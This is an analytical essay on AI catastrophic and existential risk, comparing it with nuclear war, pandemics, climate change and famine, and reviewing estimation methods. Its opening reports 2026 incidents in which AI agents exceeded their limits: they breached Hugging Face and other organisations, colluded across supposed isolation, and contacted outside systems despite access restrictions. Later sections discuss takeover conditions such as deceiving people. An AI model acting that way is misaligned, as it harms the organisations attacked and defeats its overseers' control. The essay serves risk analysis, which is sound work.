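The first two steps happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

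Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in incidents dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches happened during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. In September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models.

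Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile, or intending any harm. The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of harm without apparent hostility, if METR is right about the agents' aim. A separate RAND paper on AI agents predicts that misbehaviour, from minor mistakes to physical damage, will become a "baseline feature" of the risks that businesses and countries face.

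These incidents are limited evidence about AI in ordinary use. Most of them arose in tests where people had asked the agents to attack something, so only the choice of target was surprising. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off, and the test did not measure how often this happens in everyday tasks.

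A common reply to fears about losing control of AI is that people can switch off a faulty system. In 2026 people did switch off the agents involved, and none is known to have kept running against its developer's wishes. By the definition above, these events were unauthorised actions rather than a complete loss of control.

Switching a system off only works if people know it is misbehaving. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's earliest breach went undisclosed for about three months. A more capable system might hide its actions for longer, although these agents did not need to hide for long to do what they did.

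People also have to be willing to switch the system off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that competition between the United States and China could lead both to neglect safety, because each would fear the other gaining a decisive advantage. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this, since the company stopped valuable work while its competitors continued. But pausing a training run for a few weeks is much less disruptive than shutting down a system that hospitals, banks or armies depend on.

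The later steps remain conjecture. An AI system needs electricity, computers and people to repair them, so it would die out if civilisation collapsed, according to one argument in *Why They Disagree*. A RAND paper on robotics suggests one way around this, in which millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from becoming the bodies of hostile AI systems. Even then, the system would need working factories and power stations, or people to run them. An AI system that depends on people has a reason to keep some of them alive, which makes extinction less likely but does not prevent the system from controlling them.

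### Catastrophe by accumulation

A catastrophe could also build up from many smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the total may do permanent damage.

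Her main illustration is an imagined 2040 in which AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a public that no longer trusts any source of information will struggle to agree on how to respond to an attack on the power supply.

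Milder forms of most of these harms already exist, including convincing fake videos, mass surveillance and job losses among young workers. There is no direct evidence that the harms would reinforce one another strongly enough to cause a permanent collapse. Societies have survived severe combinations of war, unemployment and propaganda, and many recovered within a few decades. Kasirzadeh presents her scenario as a thought experiment, and it is best treated as a way to look for connections between harms rather than as a forecast.

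*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific mechanism that does not end in a sudden collapse. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies have to pay people because they need their labour, and have to make what people want because people have money to spend. Governments depend on citizens for taxes.

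If AI could do nearly all this work more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. Income would move from workers to the owners of AI, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. Citizens could still vote, strike and boycott, but strikes would have little effect if the strikers' labour were no longer needed.

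Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems use land, energy and materials more profitably. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody, but if permanent, it could still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

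There is good evidence that societies depend on human labour, and some evidence that governments treat citizens differently when they need them less. Many political scientists have found that states that rely on oil revenue tend to be less democratic, although they disagree about how strong the effect is, and Norway is an exception. But AI has not yet displaced workers on anything like the scale the argument requires. Economists already measure workers' share of income, and a sustained fall in it would be an early sign.

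Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop the process even if they noticed it, because the change that causes the harm also weakens their ability to resist it. In terms of the onset ratio, the harm grows slowly, but the time needed for an effective response keeps getting longer. A government that could tax and regulate AI companies today might find this much harder once most of its revenue came from them.

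Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this picture unrealistic because Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. In both accounts, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, but people have often organised against technologies and changed how others used them. A rise in unemployment could lead to strikes, new parties or bans long before workers lost their power.

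This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the expected outcome. It is a weaker reason to think the total risk is low, because Jedlička also thinks the struggle over AI could become a major source of harm. He argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people expecting very powerful AI, as well as from the technology itself. If he is right, an AI catastrophe might take the form of political violence, and the deaths would be hard to attribute to AI.

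### What extinction would require

The most detailed attempt to test the claim that AI could kill everyone is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the three-person team, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team examined only whether an AI system could succeed in killing humanity and ignored whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

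They examined three scenarios:

| Scenario | Why some people would probably survive | What extinction would require | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland | The team found no plausible way | AI could not cause extinction this way |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would escape infection | Several extremely lethal pathogens, rapid worldwide spread, and a way to kill the isolated survivors | Not possible to rule out |
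| Deliberate overheating | Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, such as the poles | Hundreds of millions of tonnes of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, produced without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling it "a potential falsification". However, people could make the gases without AI. AI would matter if it organised or concealed the production, but the team could not say how it would do so.

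The team concluded that in every scenario an AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintenance. The last is necessary because even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The system would therefore have to keep looking for survivors after the engineers who maintained it had died.

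Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that no intention to harm is necessary, but they consider a broader set of outcomes, including the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, neither of which requires anyone to search for the last survivors. RAND's finding also applies only to the three methods studied, so it cannot rule out accidental extinction by other means.

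The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) criticizes RAND's choice of three methods, among other points. The Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risk, argues that an AI system more intelligent than people might use a method that nobody at RAND thought of. This is possible, but it cannot be tested, and the same argument would make any future technology look like an extinction threat.

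Its better criticism is that people who seize power rarely kill everyone, because a show of force is usually enough. The Observatory gives the example of Rotterdam, where German bombing in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. Once an AI system had similar control over humanity, it could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

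The reply is right that RAND's study did not examine how an AI system might take control without mass killing. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI system would need people or robots to occupy a country, and it would have to keep their cooperation for years. The Observatory suggests that it could hire or manipulate people. The difficulty would then be controlling everyone instead of killing everyone, and there is no evidence from tests or incidents that an AI system could do either.

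The evidence that AI could cause 10 million deaths is considerably stronger than the evidence that it could cause extinction, which would require about 800 times as many. A biological attack that killed 10 million people would not require the AI system to meet any of RAND's four conditions, because a human attacker could supply the goal and do the laboratory work, and the system would not need to keep working afterwards. It is uncertain whether AI gives such an attacker enough help, but further laboratory trials could provide much of the answer.

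Extinction would require several more uncertain steps after that one, and nobody has found a safe way to test most of them. RAND's team identified ways a smaller catastrophe might lead to extinction. If several methods were used together, each would not have to be as effective, and a small population left after a collapse might not survive the next natural disaster. But these routes also require additional steps.

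Some experts still consider extinction fairly likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, puts the odds above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Such estimates must rely mostly on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. The breaches of 2026 support the first part of that reasoning, that AI agents can act outside their instructions on real computers, but provide very little evidence about whether such agents could survive or remain in control without human help.

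## Comparing how AI and the other risks work

Two hazards that could each kill 10 million people may need entirely different policies. Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, identifies four planet-wide dangers for the coming century and sees a different solution to each. In his view, climate change calls for cleaner energy, pandemics for worldwide regulation, and AI for control over its development, while nuclear weapons will remain a threat as long as nations compete for dominance.

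People who compare AI with one of these dangers often want to apply the same remedy to AI. Whether the remedy would work depends on how the harm starts and spreads, who can stop it, whether the threat of punishment deters people from causing it, and how much warning there is. It also depends on whether the source of the danger brings large benefits, because people will resist giving them up.

### Nuclear war

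*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* counts nine nuclear-armed states, and a nuclear war would start with a decision or a false alarm in one of them. The harm would spread through blast, fallout, soot and the collapse of trade. A few leaders could prevent the launch, but nobody could recall the missiles afterwards. An AI catastrophe could start from many more sources, including a badly configured test, a criminal's computer or a military programme, and the developer could stop it only while still in control of the model.

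Nuclear weapons are also countable objects made from scarce materials. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company dominates their production. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers into China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so the owner may not notice.

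Deterrence works differently too. According to an interview by 80,000 Hours, nuclear deterrence depends less on the number of warheads than on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. An attacker today could not find every enemy submarine and missile launcher, so it would have to expect retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

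V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the probability of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is a loss the attacker suffers whether or not the strike succeeds. With invented values of 1,000 for D and 10 for I, the prize must be worth at least 1,020 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and at least 9,100 if the chance is one in ten.

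The same paper finds no such restraint in a race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. It assumes that the winner would dominate every field, so the loser could not retaliate. A country that held back would be no safer, because its rival might build the dangerous system anyway. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance. AI Frontiers argues that the advantage from AI grows gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position. If so, the loser of an AI race would keep many ways to retaliate, including any nuclear weapons it already had.

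Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a substitute for the second strike, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. States would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give a rival dominance. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI development has no clear red lines, that rivals can see little of it, and that a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, also doubts in *Refining MAIM* that sabotage could reliably stop progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such a regime would probably be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and that it could lead to nuclear escalation. But the paper accepts that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear escalation.

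Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the practical task is to make the threats less dangerous. This reply is reasonable for governments, but a threat of sabotage would do little to restrain an unidentified criminal or an AI system that had already escaped control.

The risks also differ in how easily inspectors can detect a threat. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts missile silos, which are large and easy to distinguish, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall in between. Satellites can see the buildings, but the same chips may run a commercial product one day and a military project the next, and inspectors who check how a company uses them may learn its secrets. A similar problem arose in 1963, when the United States wanted seven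 inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden AI model after someone has copied it is too late.

The nuclear comparison is still useful despite these differences. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons do not depend on the two technologies being alike. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead. A proposal to freeze AI development while one country is ahead could fail for the same reason. Nuclear safety rules offer a more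 direct model, in which an operator must show that the risk is below a set limit before proceeding.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests matching the governance model to the kind of AI. Nuclear-style institutions may suit systems that are very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. He considers the governance of genetic engineering a better guide for systems that are dangerous but widely accessible. The nuclear analogy is therefore most useful for the largest training projects and most misleading for models that anyone can download.

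### Pandemics

A natural pandemic usually begins when an animal virus infects a person and then spreads to others. An engineered one would begin with an attack or a laboratory accident, but the virus would then spread in the same way, with nobody directing it. Software can also copy itself, but a large AI model needs powerful computers to run, while a virus can reproduce in the cells of each new host. An AI agent can also choose targets and change its methods within minutes, whereas a virus changes only through mutation and selection.

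People can slow an epidemic by staying at home, and survivors usually gain some immunity. Computers gain no immunity from an attack, but engineers can write one patch and send it to millions of machines within days, much faster than factories can make a vaccine. However, patches do not remove a harmful AI model that people have already copied.

Deterrence has no effect on a natural virus. Broad and Metz note in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (2026) that it works on states with biological weapons, which must fear retaliation. It works less well on a terrorist who expects to die or remain anonymous, or on someone who misuses AI.

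Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that he worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI system killing millions. History supports this, since viruses have killed millions many times and AI systems never have. But his comparison treats the two dangers as separate, and one of the main worries about AI is that it could help someone make such a virus.

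The first warning of a pandemic usually comes from people getting sick, so the harm has already begun. AI developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, which nobody can do with a natural virus. These tests are useful only if they show what the model will do after release.

AI policymakers can borrow some good habits from public health, such as reporting incidents quickly, preparing defences and restricting the most dangerous experiments. The eradication of smallpox is a misleading model for AI, because nobody benefited from keeping the virus in circulation, while millions of people and businesses want to use AI. Biotechnology is a closer match, because the same laboratories can produce medicines and pathogens.

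### Climate change

Billions of people contribute to climate change by burning fuel for ordinary purposes. The gases mix throughout the atmosphere wherever they come from, so no government can stop the warming alone. Deterrence is also weak because every large country both causes the warming and suffers from it, although some governments tax imports from countries with lax climate policies.

Scientists agree on a physical model of climate change and can measure its main cause. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the world by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.18°C per decade. Governments can therefore work out how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes a given temperature.

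AI risk has no equivalent to the relationship between carbon emissions and warming. The nearest measurable quantity is the computing power used to train a model, but nobody knows how many more deaths to expect if developers use ten times as much. Daley adds that better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and that models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without further training. The capabilities possible under a fixed limit on training would therefore change over time, as if the warming from each tonne in a carbon budget changed every year.

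The benefits of AI are also harder to separate from the danger. Fossil fuels made industrial economies possible, but the carbon dioxide they emit is a by-product, and solar panels can supply the same electricity without it. In AI, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A model with enough knowledge of viruses to design a vaccine also has much of the knowledge someone would need to make a virus more dangerous.

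The climate analogy is useful for understanding harms that build up from many small contributions, such as Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, and the value of regular scientific assessments that governments trust. But it is misleading about timing. Climate scientists warned of dangerous warming decades before the worst effects, and a policymaker who expects as much warning about AI may wait for a consensus that comes too late or never forms.

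### Famine and forced displacement

Famine and forced displacement are mostly consequences of other events, so they are best compared with the harms AI might cause. They often begin with war, drought or loss of income. Hunger then spreads as food prices rise, and displaced people move to safer districts or neighbouring countries. Governments, armed groups and donors can usually prevent the worst deaths by letting aid through and paying for it. Starving civilians as a method of warfare is a war crime, but courts have rarely tried anyone for it, so the threat of prosecution has been a weak deterrent. Famines usually give months of warning, but people may have only days to flee an invasion.

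An AI system could cause a famine by disabling the electricity, payments or transport that bring food to cities. It could also cause one while these systems still worked, if people could no longer afford food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. By his account, as many as 3 million people died, mainly because rural labourers could no longer afford rice. Other scholars dispute his harvest figures, but it is widely accepted that famines can happen this way. The absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people can no longer afford necessities, would work in much the same way.

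The comparison with famine suggests watching wages and food prices as well as total output, and preparing to give people money. But famines usually strike one region while others still have food to send. If people everywhere lost their incomes, no unaffected region could help, and the response would depend on whoever owned the AI systems and on governments still able to tax them.

| Risk | What starts it | How it spreads | Who can stop it | Does deterrence work? | Warning | Does the source bring large benefits? |
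|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Misuse, an accident or a system acting against instructions | Copied software, computer networks and reliance on the same models | The developer, while it controls the model; then defenders everywhere | Partly for states, poorly for criminals | Tests and small incidents, which may miss the danger | Yes, in most industries |
| Nuclear war | A decision or false alarm in one of nine states | Blast, fallout, soot and lost trade | A few leaders, before launch | Usually, but it could fail | Perhaps months of crisis, then minutes | Some, through nuclear power |
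| Natural pandemic | An animal virus infects people | From person to person | Health agencies and the public | No | Days to weeks after the first cases | No |
| Engineered pandemic | An attack or laboratory accident | From person to person | Laboratories and suppliers beforehand, then health agencies and the public | Partly for states, poorly for terrorists | Days to weeks, or less if released in many places | Yes, through biotechnology |
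| Climate change | Burning fuel and clearing land | Through the atmosphere | Large emitters acting together | Hardly | Decades | Yes, through energy and farming |
| Famine and forced displacement | War, drought or lost income | Food prices and movement of people | Governments, armed groups and donors | Weakly | Months for famine, days to weeks for invasion | Not applicable: these are impacts |

### Avin's classification

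Comparing whole hazards can hide similarities between their parts. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides each catastrophe into the critical system that fails, how that failure spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit the catastrophe. A critical system is one whose disruption could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the climate, the human body, food supplies and health services.

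Failures can spread through natural processes such as winds and ocean currents, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through replicators, meaning things that copy themselves. Viruses, computer worms and ideologies are all replicators. Prevention can fail for reasons ranging from one person's carelessness to a lack of cooperation between countries.

In a pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident, the critical system is the human body. A biological replicator spreads the harm, with help from airports and other transport. Avin and colleagues list ways prevention could fail, including poor individual skills, too few staff and weak international monitoring.

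An AI-driven cyberattack on hospitals and power stations fits the same framework. The critical systems would be health services and utilities, and the attack would spread through computer networks, perhaps using a digital replicator. Prevention might fail partly because a test was badly isolated and a company noticed the attack too late, as happened on a smaller scale at Hugging Face in July 2026. The two catastrophes differ in which system fails first, but both can spread through replicators and human networks, and both could leave hospitals unable to treat people.

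This makes it easier to find policies that help against several hazards. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so Avin and colleagues suggest preparing ways to produce food without it. Similarly, hospitals that can operate without their computer networks would be safer from AI agents, human hackers and faulty updates. But a policy that helps against several hazards is not automatically the best one, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probabilities of the hazards also matter.

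The classification suits sudden failures better than a gradual loss of power. Relative disempowerment would not disrupt any system that keeps people alive, so a reader using only this classification might not count it as a catastrophe.

### AI as a multiplier and a reducer of other risks

AI could make the world more dangerous without killing anyone directly. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that even existing systems could make other catastrophes more likely or weaken humanity's response to them. A war between great powers might not threaten human survival by itself, but it could push governments to use or develop weapons that do. Competition over AI could similarly raise other risks if it made governments less willing to cooperate on pandemics or nuclear arms.

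Small increases in annual risk can add up. To use invented numbers, if rivalry over AI raised the probability of nuclear war from 1% to 1.2% a year, the probability of at least one such war in a century would rise from about 63% to 70%. Historians might attribute all the deaths to nuclear weapons, even though AI had contributed to the risk.

Experts disagree about how AI would affect nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* warns that a country with much better AI might be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in one strike, which is nearly impossible today. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the analyst Edward Geist's view that AI may instead improve military deception, which would help countries hide their weapons and preserve deterrence. Both effects could happen,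 and the net result would depend on whether AI was more useful for finding weapons or for hiding them.

AI could also reduce other risks. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares solar storms, super-volcanoes, pandemics and AI, and ranks AI as probably the greatest danger and the hardest to predict. But it also suggests that AI might lower the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and solar storms. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), AI could help maintain nuclear weapons and keep them safe, provided that people continue to make the critical decisions.

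*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come all at once with an event such as the creation of superintelligent AI. Delaying AI gives researchers time to make the step safer, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to state risks that a safe superintelligence might remove.

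McAleese guesses that each year of delay would lower the existential risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, by allowing more safety research. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has put the existential risk from pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, or about 0.03% a year. On these figures, a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI by about thirty times as much as it would add to the risk from pandemics. The result depends almost entirely on McAleese's guess about safety research. If a year of research lowered the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, the delay would add more risk than it removed. McAleese also assumes that a safe superintelligence could eliminate all the other risks, which nobody can test.

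### Counting each catastrophe once

Analysts may reasonably count an AI-assisted pandemic under AI, pandemics or both, but if both totals include it, adding them counts it twice and makes the sum too high.

Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the coming century, in which no version has more than one catastrophe:

| Catastrophe (invented figures) | Versions | In the pandemic total? | In the AI total? |
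|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic without help from AI | 20 | Yes | No |
| Engineered pandemic with help from AI | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| AI catastrophe without a pathogen | 30 | No | Yes |

Pandemic specialists count 30 catastrophes and report a risk of 3%. AI specialists count 40 and report 4%. A government that adds the two reports gets 7%, but only 60 of the 1,000 versions contain a catastrophe, so the real figure is 6%. The repair is to subtract the overlap:

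P(AI or pandemic) = P(AI) + P(pandemic) − P(both) = 4% + 3% − 1% = 6%

If each catastrophe killed 100 million people, the correction would lower the expected loss from 7 million deaths to 6 million.

Published estimates of AI and pandemic risk often do not give the overlap between them, but they still set limits on the total. According to McAleese, Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at about 10% this century. Adding his 1 in 30 for pandemics gives a total of at most 13.3%. If every pandemic in his estimate were also an AI catastrophe, the total would be 10%. The overlap is probably small, because a terrorist using an obedient chatbot to design a virus would not count as a case of unaligned AI.

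The simplest way to avoid counting AI-assisted pandemics twice is to give them their own row and include that row once in the total. A Lancet Commission limits the overlap by keeping AI and natural pandemics in separate categories, since natural viruses are not designed.

Some attackers who used AI would have succeeded without it, so AI causes fewer catastrophes than it is involved in. Suppose 4 of the 10 AI-assisted pandemics would have happened anyway. Perfect AI safeguards would then prevent 36 catastrophes: the 30 AI catastrophes that do not involve a pathogen and the 6 pandemics that depended on AI. A perfect defence against engineered pathogens would prevent 30 catastrophes, including those 6 pandemics. The two figures add up to 66, although there are only 60 catastrophes, because the 6 pandemics are counted twice. A government that already had the pathogen defence should therefore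 expect AI safeguards to prevent 30 more catastrophes, not 36.

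## Estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is

All estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend at least partly on personal judgement, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Insurers, by contrast, can count house fires, and astronomers can track asteroids. Rose Hadshar, who summarised a forecasting tournament together with the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, lists estimates of extinction or existential risk from AI over roughly the next century. They range from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000.

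### What the methods can support

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a study first published in 2020, reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on possible catastrophes. About 45% relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. That 45% included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues then gave informal ratings to ten methods, and none did well on everything. These are the ratings for the eight most relevant to AI and its comparators:

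| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events | Low | Low | Low |
| Fault trees (combining the probabilities of the steps to a failure) | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (the same, but the steps can affect one another) | High to medium | High | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
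| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Low |
| Giving more weight to people with good forecasting records | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Medium |

The highest-rated method depends on having a detailed model of the risk. Scientists have such models for climate change, pandemics and asteroids, but nobody has a comparable one for AI. Probabilities for AI and climate change can therefore look equally precise in a table even though the evidence behind them is very different.

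Extrapolating from the past is difficult even for nuclear war, after 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most forecasters in its 2022 tournament took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the estimate tenfold or more.

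Some forecasters counted near misses instead, such as the Cuban missile crisis. The yearly probability of war is then the number of near misses per year times the chance that each one ends in war. With invented figures, ten near misses in 80 years give 0.125% a year if that chance is 1 in 100, and 1.25% if it is 1 in 10. Nobody can measure that chance directly. Anyone who treats the breaches by AI agents in 2026 as near misses has the same problem, because the chance that such a breach ends in catastrophe can't be measured directly either.

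Experts can disagree widely even when they use a clear model. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic, as did Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such research himself. Both sides multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it would spread outside the laboratory. Beard and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

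Seth Baum pointed out in a reply, introduced in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, that more rigorous methods take more time and skill. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment* but thought researchers could easily improve on both counts. Some of the improvements they had suggested take little time. For example, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who published personal estimates mentioned having done any.

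### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known estimate from causal steps in 2021. He considered the risk that AI systems would seek power against people's wishes by 2070, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position: 65%
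- People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%
- Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use: 40%
- Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage: 65%
- This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity: 40%
- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%

The probabilities of the first four steps multiply to about 14%, and all six to about 5%. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would increase the total to 12%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 1.8%, yet few people could honestly claim to know any of these probabilities to within ten points. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

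Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own estimates. These ranged from well under 0.001%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares objected that dividing a prediction into many steps tends to make it look unlikely, because people hesitate to give any single step a probability close to 100%. A chain of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith's total leaves out deliberate misuse of AI.

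The method is still useful for finding where people disagree. Two people whose overall estimates are 1% and 30% can compare their answers step by step, and may find that they differ mainly about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. Researchers can then look for evidence on that question.

### Asking AI researchers

The largest survey to ask about risk is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

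About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so the sample may overrepresent researchers with strong views. The survey also gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups. When the question specified that the catastrophe would result from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median rose from 5% to 10%. Those probabilities can't both be right, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction. The respondents who got the more specific question probably imagined a vivid story. If one extra phrase can double the answer, the difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys means very little.

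The format of the question can matter far more than this. In a separate survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. In the discussion under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader points out that the odds format produced estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. People who answer in percentages tend to choose numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries and lightning. The survey's examples of very unlikely events may also have lowered the answers. An employee of the institute replied that experts and experienced forecasters were probably less susceptible to these effects, but gave this as an opinion without test results.

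In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mainly about their attitudes, and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Most arguments that AI could cause extinction rely on this idea, so a large survey of AI researchers partly measures the views of people who have not encountered the argument.

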